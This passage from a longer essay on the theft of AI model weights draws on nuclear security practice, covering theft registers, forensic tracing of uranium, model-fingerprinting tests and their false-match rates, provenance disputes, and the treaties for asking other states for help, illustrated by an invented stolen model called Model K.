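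*Severity* matters because trivial and dangerous losses count the same in a raw total. JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency, breaks down the 20 thefts that states reported to the ITDB for 2024. Eighteen involved radioactive sources in the two least dangerous of the IAEA's five categories, and ten of those were still missing. The other two involved more dangerous sources, and both had been found. Reporting only that half the stolen sources were missing would hide the fact that the missing ones were all in the least dangerous categories. For weights, a register could record how many months the stolen model was ahead of the best open-weight one, since a longer lead deserves more concern.

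A register should also record whether each report led a host to remove a file, another developer to close the same security hole, or police to seize a copy. The Frontier Model Forum says that sharing has led to concrete improvements at its members, and a count of those improvements would make this claim easier to judge.

Drills could test whether a company would detect and report a theft, without waiting for a real one. With management's consent but without warning the security team, an auditor could copy a worthless file the size of a model out of the company's data centre and time how long the report took to reach the agency. If nothing had arrived after a week, the agency would know that its empty register was weak evidence that no models had been stolen.

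## Proving that a found model is the stolen one

If police seize a disk with a large AI model on it, or a researcher finds one on a file-sharing site, an entry in a register helps them only if somebody can establish whether the found model is the stolen one. Nuclear laboratories have dealt with a similar problem since the early 1990s. They can sometimes trace material to a single mine or reactor, but sometimes only to a part of the world. Tests on weights can be more specific, but they require either the file or a way to query the model.

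### How a laboratory traces uranium

Keegan, Kristo and colleagues, in *Nuclear Forensics*, describe the main properties that a laboratory measures:

- **Isotopic composition.** Uranium atoms come in several weights, called isotopes. Natural uranium contains 0.72% uranium-235, and enrichment raises that share. Uranium-236 forms in reactors, so finding it means that the material contains recycled fuel.
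- **Age since last purification.** Uranium-234 slowly decays into thorium-230. Purifying the uranium removes the thorium and restarts the clock. About 2.8 of every million uranium-234 atoms decay each year, so a sample with 18 thorium atoms per million has gone about 6.4 years without purification.
- **Impurities.** Traces of other elements come from the ore or from processing. The pattern of rare-earth elements is especially useful because processing hardly changes it.

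Investigators can date nuclear material without a comparison sample, but they can learn little from its impurities until they compare them with those in material of known origin. Keegan and colleagues note that the lack of a good reference library can be the limiting factor in an investigation.

With the right samples, the method can be very precise. In 2009, Australian police found uranium ore concentrate in a raid on an illegal drug laboratory. Its rare earths, strontium and lead matched samples from Mary Kathleen, a disused Australian mine. Its measured age suggested it was produced in 1964, which the investigators thought was too early. Incomplete purification makes material look older than it is, so they relied on the impurities instead.

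### Three seizures in twelve years

On 29 May 1999, Bulgarian customs officers at Ruse stopped a nervous driver with hardly any luggage and an unusually clean car. They found a document that mentioned "U235", and then a lead container hidden in an air compressor. The container held a glass ampoule of black powder. Police made similar finds in Paris in 2001 and in Chisinau, Moldova, in 2011. Keegan and colleagues give the figures for the first two cases, and Smith's *Case Studies of a Nuclear Forensics Examination* (2021) gives those for the third.

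| Seizure | Amount | Uranium-235 | Uranium-236 | Last purification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruse, 1999 | 4 g | 72.7% | 12.1% | November 1993 (± 50 days) |
| Paris, 2001 | 0.5 g | 72.6% | 12.2% | November 1994 (± 100 days) |
| Chisinau, 2011 | 4.4 g | 72.7% | 12.1% | December 1992 (± 1 year) |

So much uranium-236 is unusual, and the close match suggests one source. The Ruse and Paris powders were purified about a year apart, so they probably came from different batches. The Chisinau date is imprecise, but it fits the Ruse batch and not the Paris one.

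The packaging was nearly identical too. All three lead containers had a lining of yellow wax coloured with barium chromate, which is not common in North America. Smith reports that the material probably came from an industrial plant in the former Soviet Union that reprocessed used fuel. Investigators could rule out North America, but the exact source remains "inconclusive".

The link between the cases was still worth establishing because the Paris seller had offered 30 kg and the Moldovan group up to 9 kg, but the three seizures together yielded less than 9 grams.

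A court doesn't usually need to know where uranium came from. According to Keegan and colleagues, prosecutors are likely to rely on simple properties, such as enrichment, that show the material is illegal to hold. (This approach failed in the Ruse case because Bulgaria had no law against holding such material at the time, and the driver was convicted only of a customs offence.) Holding a file of model weights is not illegal in itself, and many people have one on their laptops. A prosecution over a stolen model therefore depends much more on showing whose model it is.

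### Exact copies

If the police seize an unaltered copy of Model K, they can identify it in minutes by comparing the hashes of its 200 files with those on the report form. Two different files practically never have the same hash.

Comparing file hashes fails if the thief has altered the files, for example by storing each weight in 4 bits or fine-tuning the whole model. Even repacking the same weights into 100 files instead of 200 changes every hash. The developer can deal with repacking by also hashing each layer's weights. If someone retrained only a few layers, the others would still match. But if nothing matches, the model could be either an altered copy or an unrelated one.

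A hash also can't distinguish a stolen copy from an authorised one. The developer could make a few harmless changes to the weights, different for each outside host, so that the hash of a leaked copy would show which host had held it.

### Fingerprints in the weights

A fingerprint is a trait of a model that can survive changes to the model. Researchers look for one in the weights, in the activity inside the running model, or in its answers. They need the suspect model's file to compare weights or internal activity, but they can compare answers just by querying the model. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) notes that answers vary more by chance and give less reliable results.

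Ritch (2026), in *Spanner*, compares how the layers of two models relate the tokens both models use, and expresses the difference as an angle. The angle is zero for identical models and close to a right angle, or 1.57 radians, for unrelated ones. Rearranging a model's numbers in ways that leave its answers unchanged does not change the angle. Compressing a small model to half a byte per weight produced an angle of 0.26, so a thief who did this to Model K would probably not hide its origin. The typical angle was 0.14 for fine-tuned models and 0.15 between a merged model (a blend of two or more others) and each of its parents.

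Ritch then tried Spanner on 117 models, including 83 pairs in which one model had been trained from the other's weights. With the threshold set to raise a false alarm for 1% of unrelated pairs, Spanner detected 82 of the 83 pairs (98.8%). PhyloLM, an older test that compares models' answers, detected 66.3%. Spanner missed the pair made up of a Llama model with eight billion weights and a version that Meta had cut down to one billion and then trained by distillation. Its detection rate fell to 94% when Ritch added unrelated models from the same company to the comparison. Long further training also weakens the signal.

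Two other tests made no errors on smaller collections. *AWM* (Zeng et al., 2026) correctly classified 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs, covering six kinds of further training and alteration. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) identified the correct parent of 13 out of 13 models and raised no false alarms on 107 unrelated pairs. The program reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a typical 15-gigabyte file, so large searches would require far fewer resources.

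These are good results, but with no false alarms in 107 attempts, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 2.8%. Supporting a claim that the rate is at most 0.1% would require testing roughly 3,000 unrelated pairs without a false alarm.

Researchers have paid less attention to tests of a model's internal activity. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a model by the patterns that appear inside it when it refuses a request. The method identified 76 derived models with high accuracy and still worked after compression, fine-tuning and merging, but it is vulnerable to attacks that break a model's safety training. Many thieves would want to remove that training, so the method seems a poor choice as the only fingerprint for a dangerous model.

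### Fingerprints in the answers

In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) identify a model by its mistakes. They start with 3,000 multiple-choice questions and look for 40 to which the original model consistently gives a wrong answer that an unrelated model seldom gives. They then put the 40 questions to the suspect model, changing the order of the options each time so that a habit of choosing "A" doesn't affect the result. In one example, a fine-tuned descendant of a Qwen model gave the same answer as the original on 39 of the 40 questions, while an unrelated Qwen model matched it on 10. With randomly chosen questions, the gap was narrower, at 32 to 21.

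| Test | Needs | Models tested | Alterations covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanner | Weights | 117 models, including 83 parent-child pairs | Fine-tuning; compression and merging in separate trials | 98.8% found at 1% false alarms |
| modelDNA | Weights | 15 models against 8 possible parents | Fine-tuning, long further training, merging, some compression | 13 of 13 found; 0 of 107 false alarms |
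| Stemma | Answers | 56 models in 770 pairs | Fine-tuning, merging, compression, distillation | 87.8% found at 1% false alarms |

Four earlier tests found only 7% to 19% of the related pairs in Stemma's collection. The weakest was LLMPrint, which had beaten its rivals on about 700 suspect models in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025). Much of the gap arose because some models received the questions as plain text and others received the same text in a chat format. When every model received plain text, the best of the four found 81.6% of the pairs, compared with 89.8% for Stemma. A published detection rate may therefore not hold for a suspect model behind an unfamiliar chat service.

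Two models can also give similar answers for innocent reasons. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) found in *TokenPrint* that models trained separately on identical data scored 0.48 for similarity, while models fine-tuned from a shared base scored 0.39. After they corrected for vocabulary, the two scores were almost equal.

Distillation can also make one model answer like another. In the four cases where Ritch could compare a distilled model's weights with its teacher's, the angle was about 1.57, as it would be for unrelated models. If a suspect resembles Model K in its answers but not in its weights, distillation is a likely explanation. A test based on answers is therefore better suited to choosing which suspects to examine more closely than to proving theft.

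None of these results shows how well a test works against a deliberately disguised model. Ritch didn't test this, and Zhang and colleagues assume that the suspect model's owner is not trying to evade detection. The models were also small. The largest in Stemma's collection has 14 billion weights, about a seventieth of Model K's trillion.

### Two thousand false matches

Ritch counted 3,265,679 public models on Hugging Face on 23 November 2026. Suppose the developer of Model K scans two million public models, five of which are altered copies of it. The test finds all five, and it raises a false alarm for only 0.1% of unrelated models, which is better than any of the published tests has demonstrated:

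- false matches: 2,000,000 × 0.001 ≈ 2,000
- true matches: 5
- share of matches that are true: 5 ÷ 2,005 ≈ 1 in 400

An investigator who accused the owner of every matching model would make about 400 false accusations for each correct one. The test has a low error rate, but stolen copies are so rare that its false matches far outnumber them.

A second test helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. With the same false-alarm rate, it would rule out all but about two of the 2,000 innocent models, and five of the remaining seven matches would be true. The odds that a randomly chosen model is stolen start at 1 to 400,000. Each match multiplies them by 1,000, first to 1 to 400 and then to 2.5 to 1.

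With Stemma's published rates for the second test, about 20 false matches and 4.4 true ones would remain, so fewer than one in five would be true. The two tests may also share a weakness. For example, both might falsely match models trained on the same data. If the second test repeated a fifth of the first test's false matches, about 400 would remain, and only one match in 80 would be true.

A better second test uses the order of a model's training data. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that models memorize later passages slightly better than earlier ones. The test measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each passage and checks whether it rises with the passage's position in the original training run. Developers normally shuffle the data at random, so an unrelated model's probabilities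 should not follow that order, even if it trained on the same texts.

They tried this on more than 40 fine-tuned models with between 1 and 12 billion weights. In all but six cases, the chance of such a strong pattern arising by coincidence was at most about one in 100 million. At that threshold, a scan of two million models would give 0.02 false matches on average. Because the shuffle was random, this probability can be calculated exactly, without a reference library of unrelated models. A positive result shows that the suspect depends in some way on the developer's training run, but proving that somebody took the file still requires comparing the weights.

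Very few public models are nearly as large as Model K, so the developer can also narrow the search by size before running any test. If only 2,000 of the two million were big enough, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would give two false matches, though the search would miss a copy that somebody had made smaller. Other evidence can also make a match more convincing. If police seize a disk from a man who rented the server that received the stolen data, and already think it as likely as not that the disk holds Model K, a match on the same test raises the odds that it does to 1,000 to 1.

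Some matches would correctly identify relatives of Model K that were not stolen. If the developer had earlier published an open-weight relative of Model K, people might have made thousands of legitimate models from it. Bin Adil and Aamir cite a finding that over 60% of the models on Hugging Face have no parent model listed, so the developer would have to investigate many of the matching models by hand.

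### A dispute that ended and one that didn't

On 1 January 2026, the head of a South Korean AI company accused Upstage, another South Korean AI company, of building its Solar Open 100B model from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Upstage was taking part in a government project that required participants to train their models from scratch. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, the accusation was based on a 96.8% similarity in certain sections of the models' LayerNorm parameters, a small set of weights that rescale the numbers passing between layers.

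Upstage replied that these parameters are similar in any two language models. This is plausible, because they are often positive numbers of about the same size. For example, the invented lists (1, 1.2, 0.9) and (1.1, 0.9, 1) go up and down in different places, yet their cosine similarity, the usual measure, is 98%. A score of 96.8% therefore means little until somebody has computed the same score for models known to be unrelated.

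The next day, Upstage showed its training logs and checkpoints (copies of the model saved at intervals during training) at a public session in Seoul. Digital Today reports that about 70 people from industry and government attended and about 2,000 watched online at once. On 3 January the accuser apologised and said he had gone public before checking further. The training records seem to have settled the dispute, because a company that had only altered someone else's model would have found it hard to produce them.

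An earlier dispute, over Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE model, was left unresolved. After Huawei released the model on 30 June 2025, an anonymous group called HonestAGI published an analysis suggesting that Huawei had built it from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B. Bin Adil and Aamir report that the group found a correlation of 0.927 between certain patterns in the two models' weights, where unrelated models typically score between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied the accusation on 5 July and said that it had followed the relevant standards when it drew on other open-source code, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. The analysis later disappeared from its host site, according to The Decoder, and no neutral party repeated the work.

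The evidence against Pangu looks stronger than the evidence against Solar, because it included a comparison to unrelated models. But a high correlation doesn't rule out some other cause, and Huawei published nothing like Upstage's logs. In a case of theft, the suspect would have even less reason to cooperate. If a company claims to have trained a model itself, a court could still ask for its training records and weigh their absence as evidence.

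### Records to make before a theft

A developer can compute a hash or a fingerprint at any time while it still has the original weights. Other evidence is lost if nobody keeps it during training. To have a good chance of proving ownership later, the developer should keep:

- **Hashes** of every file and of each layer's weights.
- **Fingerprints**, together with the scores of many unrelated models and a threshold fixed in advance. Otherwise, the accused can object that the developer tried several measures and chose the one that looked worst.
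- **The order of the training data**, or at least a random sample of passages with their positions. The method used by Kuditipudi and colleagues is impossible without it.
- **The random starting values** of the weights. Tong et al., in *SeedPrints*, found that these leave a mark that lasts through training and later adaptation.
- **Training logs and checkpoints**, like those that Upstage showed.

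The accused may also object that the developer invented these records after the theft. To rebut this, the developer can compute a single hash of all the records when training ends and deposit it with a notary or a government agency. The hash reveals nothing about the records' contents. If the records later produce the same hash, they must have existed on the date of the deposit. The developer should store the records apart from the weights, because a thief who copied both could present the records as proof that the model was his own work.

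Whoever finds a suspect copy has to keep records as well. Smith stresses that nuclear investigators need an unbroken chain of custody, which documents who controlled a sample at every moment. For a seized disk, the police can compute a hash of the entire contents on the spot and examine only a duplicate. Anyone can then check that nobody has changed the evidence. Here, the ease of copying is an advantage. Some nuclear tests destroy part of the sample, whereas a court can give the defence's experts a complete copy of the weights. (Each of those copies could leak in turn, so the experts should work on the court's own machines.)

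Police who find an unknown model may not know which developer to ask. Many states keep, or could keep, a national library of the nuclear material they produce and use, which can show whether a seized sample came from inside the country. A national laboratory could keep a similar library of secret models' fingerprints and compare a found model with all of them at once. The fingerprints would need little storage, as one of modelDNA's takes up about 1.5 megabytes, but the laboratory would need tight security because a leaked fingerprint could help a thief disguise a stolen copy.

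### Copies that nobody can test

A nuclear laboratory can examine only material that somebody has seized, and a test that compares weights similarly requires a copy of the suspect model's weights. A test based on the model's answers requires the thief to let outsiders use the model. If he runs Model K privately on his own computers, the developer can't perform either test.

The developer might still come across text that the model wrote. Kuditipudi and colleagues also tested whether a developer can identify the source from text alone. One method measures the overlap between the text and the training data, and needs several hundred thousand tokens to work well. The other needs only a few hundred tokens, but the developer has to repeat the last part of the training run, perhaps 1%, several times with the data in a different order. The developer then checks whether the text fits the original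 model unusually well.

This would be expensive for a frontier model. At the $78 million that RAND quoted for training GPT-4, repeating 1% of the run would cost about $780,000, and ten repetitions nearly $8 million. The researchers have demonstrated the method only on much smaller models. The developer would also need to know which text to test, and a government that used Model K to search for flaws in other countries' software might never publish the model's output.

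## Asking other states for help

Police have no authority to search a server in another country, so if investigators trace Model K to a rented machine abroad, their government has to ask the authorities there to act. Nuclear treaties require states to warn each other and to answer requests for help, though fewer of these treaties apply to an ordinary theft than their titles suggest. Two cybercrime treaties are more directly useful for stolen weights, because much of the work is saving computer records before somebody deletes them.

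### Nuclear treaties that cover theft

The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material comes closest to a general duty to report a theft. States agreed to widen it in 2005, and the changes took effect in 2016. The Centre for International Law's *2005 Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2005) reproduces the amended text. Under Article 5, after a theft or a credible threat of one, the state concerned must take steps to inform, "as soon as possible", any other states it considers affected, and the IAEA where appropriate. If a state asks for help in recovering material, the other parties must cooperate "to the maximum feasible extent", within the limits of their own law. They must also ensure that recovered material is returned.

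Article 5 is stricter about sabotage than about theft. A state asked for help after sabotage must promptly decide whether it can assist, and reply. The paragraph on theft has no such rule, so a slow answer to a request about stolen plutonium would be hard to call a breach.

Other articles narrow the duty further. Article 1 limits it to plutonium and certain forms of uranium, which leaves out the caesium and cobalt in hospitals and factories. Article 2 excludes material for military purposes. Article 6 lets a party withhold information if its own law forbids disclosure or if sharing would endanger its security. However, Article 11A prevents countries from treating nuclear theft as a political offence, for which they often refuse extradition.

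The Nuclear Terrorism Convention covers every kind of radioactive material that could cause death, serious injury or substantial damage. Under Article 2, possessing such material is an offence only if the holder intends to cause that harm (Centre for International Law, *2005 International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism*, 2005). Where that condition is met, states have strong duties to help one another. Article 7 requires them to warn one another without delay, including about preparations, through liaison points staffed at all hours. Article 11 obliges a state that finds a suspect on its territory to prosecute or extradite him, and Article 14 requires "the greatest measure of assistance" with evidence.

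Article 18 covers material the police have seized. The state holding the material must first make it harmless. After any trial, the state returns the material to the state that owns it, the home state of a private owner, or the state from which it was stolen. It then tells the IAEA what it has done.

### Treaties that cover accidents and emergencies

The two conventions of September 1986 have different triggers. The Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) requires a state to notify others only if an accident releases radioactive material, or probably will, and the release may cross a border and matter for safety there. The state may also report other accidents. The notice gives the time, place and nature of the accident, and the state adds further details as it learns them.

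The Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) lets a state ask for help in a nuclear accident or "radiological emergency", wherever the emergency began. A state that receives a request may refuse, but it must promptly decide whether it can help and on what terms. More unusually, each party must tell the IAEA in advance, within its means, which experts and equipment it could lend and what it would charge. The convention also settles matters that could otherwise delay help, such as who directs the foreign team (normally the host country), who pays, and whether anyone can sue the team.

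| Convention | Does an ordinary theft trigger it? | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| Physical protection, as amended | Yes, for civilian plutonium and uranium | Warn the states concerned; help with recovery on request |
| Nuclear terrorism | Only if somebody intends serious harm | Warn, investigate, share evidence, return seized material |
| Early notification | No, unless it leads to a release that may cross a border | Notify affected states at once |
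| Assistance | Only if it creates a radiological emergency | Answer requests promptly; list available help in advance |

The stolen density gauge from the earlier example falls through all the duties to warn. It contains caesium, the thief probably wanted the van, and no radiation is likely to reach another country. The government can still report it to the ITDB, but that is voluntary. (The reverse also holds. As the IAEA points out in its guidelines, a report to the ITDB does not release a state from any treaty duty.)

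A treaty on stolen weights would have the same gap if states based it on the nuclear terrorism or nuclear accident conventions. The theft of Model K causes no release, and at first nobody knows what the thief intends. The physical protection convention is the better template because the theft of material is enough to trigger its provisions on assistance.

### The emergency channel and the register of teams

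The IAEA runs a secure website for urgent messages, the Unified System for Information Exchange in Incidents and Emergencies (USIE). It has more than 1,400 users from over 150 states and 19 international organisations, according to the IAEA's *USIE 20 Years of 24/7 Secure Nuclear and Radiological Emergency Communication*. An official logs in with two-factor authentication and fills in a standard form. The IAEA receives an alert, and the system notifies other users when a report appears. The system covers thefts as well as accidents, because contacts under the physical protection convention can also use it to notify the IAEA of an incident.

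The same website carries requests for help, which go to the Response and Assistance Network (RANET), a register of what states have offered to lend. The IAEA's page *Response and Assistance Network (RANET)* lists services such as decontamination, measuring the radiation doses people have received, and analysing samples. Registered states can also help find and recover lost or stolen radioactive sources, according to another IAEA page. By March 2024, 43 countries had registered (Gulf Today, 2024). Registering does not commit a state to help. The United Arab Emirates, for example, had registered radiation surveys and medical support, but its authorities still have to approve each mission.

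Practice matters as much as the software. USIE has one copy of its site for exercises and another for training, so officials can learn the form before they need it in an emergency.

A similar register would work well for stolen weights. Few police forces could examine a server that holds a trillion-weight model, and fewer could run a fingerprint test on it. A country could list a team that can copy large disks without altering them, a laboratory that can compare models, or a prosecutor who knows the relevant law. Each entry would state the price and the notice needed. A nuclear laboratory often needs a sample, but sending Model K to a foreign laboratory would create another copy, so the specialists should go to the machine or send their test to it.

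### The cobalt theft in Mexico, December 2013

On 28 November 2013, a truck left Tijuana for a radioactive waste store near Mexico City, carrying a cobalt-60 source from a hospital's old cancer-treatment machine. The truck lacked the tracking and security equipment it should have had (Johnston, 2014, *Hueypoxtla source theft, 2013*). On 2 December, thieves stole the truck while the driver and his assistant were stopped at a petrol station. The IAEA (2013) puts the theft at about 08:00 UTC, or 2 a.m. local time, while Johnston puts it at 1 a.m.

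Mexico's nuclear regulator told the IAEA's emergency centre about the theft, and the authorities issued a press release to warn the public. The IAEA offered to help if Mexico asked. The agency publicly announced the theft on 4 December, according to Dawn's *Truck loaded with radioactive waste stolen in Mexico*. None of the four treaties clearly required Mexico to tell anyone. Cobalt is outside the physical protection convention, an early theory was that the thieves did not know what they had, and no radioactive release had crossed a border.

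At about 20:00 UTC on 4 December, 60 hours after the theft, Mexican police tracked the device to a field near Hueypoxtla, very close to where the thieves had stolen the truck. Somebody had removed the source from its shielding. The IAEA (2013) reported its activity as 3,000 curies (111 terabecquerels), which puts it in the most dangerous of the agency's five categories. Being close to such a source for a few minutes to an hour would probably kill a person. Police sealed off the area within 500 metres.

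Recovery took longer than the search. A Mexican official said that cleanup could take weeks because the authorities had no suitable robot, and that they were considering asking the IAEA, the United States or Canada for help, according to Chicago Defender's *Mexico*. Mexico's Federal Police eventually recovered the source with their own robot on the evening of 10 December. One man had skin damage from carrying the source on his shoulder, and another 60 to 70 people came forward for tests, which found no sign of overexposure, the IAEA's *Mexico Safely Recovers Abandoned Radioactive Source* (2013) reported. Police arrested six suspects, who seemed unharmed, according to World Nuclear News' *Arrests following Mexican source theft*.

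The international notice apparently did little to help find the source. Local police found it near the scene on the same day that the IAEA made the theft public. After the recovery, the IAEA still said it was ready to help on request, which suggests that Mexico never formally asked. The notice could have helped if events had gone differently. If the truck had gone north to the border, American officers would have needed to know what was in it, and if the Federal Police had had no robot, Mexico would already have been in touch with people who could find one.

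Mexico was clearly right to warn the thieves publicly that what they had stolen could kill them, and to advise anyone who had touched it to see a doctor. A thief who didn't know what he had taken would learn from a similar warning about Model K only that the file was valuable and could not hurt him. This is one more reason to keep the first notice private.

### Two treaties for digital evidence

A government looking for stolen weights needs records of who rented a server, when they connected and where the data went next. Hosting companies may delete these within days. The 2001 Convention on Cybercrime, usually called the Budapest Convention, has a procedure for this problem. It had 82 parties on 2 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026).

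Article 35 requires each party to run a contact point around the clock that can give immediate help with an investigation. Under Article 29, one party can ask another to have data preserved, which saves time because the host only has to keep the data, not yet hand it over. For a computer break-in, the state receiving the request can't require that the conduct be a crime under its own law before it orders preservation. The host must then keep the data for at least 60 days while the requesting state prepares a full request to see it. If that request arrives in time, the host must keep the data until the authorities decide on it.

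Article 30 is particularly useful for tracing stolen weights. If the records show that the data passed through a company in another country, the state holding the records must quickly disclose enough to identify that company and the route. Investigators can then send the next preservation request without waiting months for the complete records.

The convention also lets states cooperate on electronic evidence of any crime, not only hacking. This matters because the known leaks of LLaMA and Mistral's model seem to have come through people who had legitimate access. Such a person may not have hacked anything but could still have stolen a trade secret.

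The United Nations Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, has a similar contact network and similar preservation rules. Its advantage is that it could attract states that have never wanted to join a treaty drawn up by the Council of Europe. It covers electronic evidence of "serious crimes", defined as those with a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison under national law.

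The UN Convention against Cybercrime is almost certainly still not in force in late 2026. It takes effect 90 days after the 40th ratification, according to Global Partners Digital's *UN Cyber Processes (AHC & UNCC)*. Seventy-two states signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, and the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime (2025) expected that the ratifications would not take long, but six months later only three states had ratified. Qatar was first, followed by Azerbaijan on 15 April 2026 (Dutch Treaty Database, *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*) and Viet Nam two days later (VOV World, *Vietnam promotes global participation in UN Convention against Cybercrime*, 2026). For the treaty to be in force by the start of December, another 37 states would have had to ratify by early September. States are still signing it, and an update to the Dutch Treaty Database shows that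 India, Kuwait, Norway and San Marino did so on 25 September.

The main human-rights objection is that the treaty lets each country decide how to protect rights, including countries with a record of abusing them. *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, a page on Kris Yotam's wiki, lists this among the criticisms. The treaty's definition of a serious crime strengthens the objection, because a government that punishes insulting its president with five years in prison can ask other parties for a critic's messages. A state may refuse a request if it has substantial grounds to think the purpose is to punish someone for their political opinions, but it doesn't have to, and a friendly government may choose not to.

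This could affect cases about weights too. Suppose an engineer leaves a country with documents showing that a state-backed developer hid the dangers of its model. Her government could accuse her of stealing the weights and ask for her phone records. A state that receives a request about stolen weights should therefore ask for some evidence that a model file left the developer's machines, such as the time and size of the transfer.

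### A request for help with Model K

In the invented case, the intruder copied Model K between 02:10 and 02:23 on 9 March, and an engineer noticed at 08:30. The data went to a rented server in a second country. Suppose both countries are parties to the Budapest Convention, and the victim's government sends its first request at 10:00 that morning.

| Date | Request to the second country | Where it can stall |
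|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Preserve all records connected with the server | The host has kept few records, or tells its customer about the order |
| 10 March | Disclose where the data went next | The next company is in a country outside the convention |
| 20 April | Hand over the records; seize the machine or copy its disks | A judge finds no crime under local law; the disks are encrypted or wiped; other customers share the machine |
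| 20 April | Question the customer who rented it | The name is false, the customer lives elsewhere, or he stays silent |
| After any trial | Destroy the seized copy and confirm this in writing | Another agency in the second country wants to keep it |

The first request is the most urgent and should be broad. Suppose the host deletes its records after seven days, so on 9 March it has records going back only to 2 March. On 20 March, investigators discover that the intruder first used the stolen password on 28 February, and they want records from the whole period. If the government asked only for records from the night of 9 March, the host will have deleted those from the previous week by then. Even a broad request on 9 March would not have saved the records from 28 February and 1 March, which the host had already deleted.

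The server's records are also more useful than the server itself. About 22,000 seconds passed between the end of the transfer and when the engineer noticed, enough time for the server to send 27 more copies at 800 seconds each. Seizing the server would remove only one copy, while the records could show where any others went. If they went to servers in five countries, the government would have five more requests to send, and it would help if its contacts could send them all the same day.

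The formal request of 20 April arrives 42 days after the preservation order, before the 60 days run out on 8 May. The hardest legal question is still whether anyone has broken the second country's law. The intruder who entered the developer's system probably has, but the customer may only have rented a server and received a file. A country with no law against that could have only a minor offence to charge, as Bulgaria did after the Ruse seizure. The physical protection convention avoids this problem by requiring its parties to make theft of nuclear material a crime, and a treaty on weights would need a similar clause.

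Seizing a machine from a data centre can also shut down other customers' services, because a rented "server" is often a share of a larger one. Copying the part of the disk used by the customer under investigation is usually enough. The police can then send the files' hashes to the developer's government, and if they match the hashes on the report form, nobody needs to send the weights.

The second country now has a copy of Model K in a police store. The Nuclear Terrorism Convention's rule on returning seized material makes little sense here, since the developer still has the original and the police could easily keep another copy. The convention's requirement to make the material harmless applies better. For weights, this could mean encrypting the copy, keeping it off any network, and destroying it when the court no longer needs it. The 1986 assistance convention also has a useful rule that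 states may use confidential information from a mission only for that mission. Neither rule would stop a determined intelligence service from taking a copy, so the victim's government would have to consider whom it trusts before asking for a seizure. Asking for preservation is less risky because the request need not mention the model.

### When the receiving state is behind the theft

All these procedures depend on the other country's willingness to help. A government that ordered the theft won't help, and one that tolerates the thieves may do as little as it can without openly refusing. For several weeks, the requesting state could be unable to tell either of them from a government that is honest but slow.

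The nuclear treaties offer no good remedy when a state refuses to help. Officials can cite national security to withhold information, and both the physical protection and nuclear terrorism conventions exclude much of what armed forces do on duty. Article 22 of the Nuclear Terrorism Convention gives the victim state's police no right to investigate on another state's territory. *Nuclear Security Briefing Book* (Bowen, Cottee and colleagues, 2016) lists the lack of a verification mechanism among the physical protection convention's problems. Inspectors cannot go in to check whether a government has stolen uranium that it denies having.

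Taking another state to court is slow, and that state may have opted out in advance. Under the Nuclear Terrorism Convention, a dispute goes first to negotiation and then to arbitration. If the parties can't organise the arbitration within six months, either can take the dispute to the International Court of Justice, unless one of them opted out when it joined the convention. Azerbaijan has already opted out of the equivalent clause in the new cybercrime treaty, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. Even if the other state cooperated, the process would take up most of the time for which a leading model stays ahead of open-weight ones.

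Outside the treaties, governments rely mainly on deterrence. Bowen and colleagues argue that a state is unlikely to give terrorists a nuclear weapon, because others might trace the weapon and retaliate. This argument is much weaker for a state that steals model weights for its own use. The theft kills nobody, proof may take months and depend on tests the thief can prevent, and few governments would risk a war over a copied file. The likely responses are expulsions, indictments and sanctions, including export bans on the recipients of the weights.

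The closest nuclear precedent involved information rather than material. In 1975 the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan left his job in the Netherlands and returned home with knowledge of secret uranium centrifuge designs, which Pakistan used in its weapons programme. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because he had not properly received the summons. No treaty on stolen nuclear material could have brought the designs back, and Khan later sold them to other countries. Stolen weights held by a government would be at least as hard to recover.

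A victim that only suspects the receiving state of being behind the theft has to decide whether to ask it for help. Let *q* be the chance that the state is behind the theft, *G* the value of the records if an honest state saves them, and *L* the damage if a dishonest one learns that somebody has noticed the theft. Asking is worthwhile if (1 − *q*) × *G* is greater than *q* × *L*. If *q* is 30%, silence is better only when *L* is more than 2.3 times *G*. If *q* is 80%, silence is better whenever *L* is more than a quarter of *G*.

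The victim can reduce *L* by writing a careful request. If the request gives only an address, a time and an amount of data, the thief learns only that somebody saw the transfer. The request should leave out how the developer noticed, what the model can do, and its hashes, which could help a government that is still deciding whether to buy the file from criminals. An unanswered request is also of some use. If the state usually replies to preservation requests within a day but ignores this one for two weeks, the silence is weak but documented evidence of complicity.

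### A notice between the United States and China

If civilian uranium were stolen, the United States and China would have a clear way to ask each other for help, because both belong to all four nuclear treaties and can use the IAEA's emergency channel. These arrangements don't cover model weights, and the cybercrime treaties don't fill the gap between the two countries. China is not a party to the Budapest Convention, which the United States has joined. China has signed the UN cybercrime convention, but the United States did not sign it in Hanoi. The United States was also absent from later talks on the treaty's rules and "continues to review and consider" its position, according to the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime.

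The two states could use older channels to ask each other for help. A bilateral agreement on legal assistance, in force since 2001, allows either to request evidence in a criminal case, though the other can refuse on grounds of sovereignty or security. Both are members of Interpol, whose constitution bars it from political and military matters, so it could circulate a request about a gang but is unlikely to circulate one about an intelligence service. Either state can also send a request through its ambassador.

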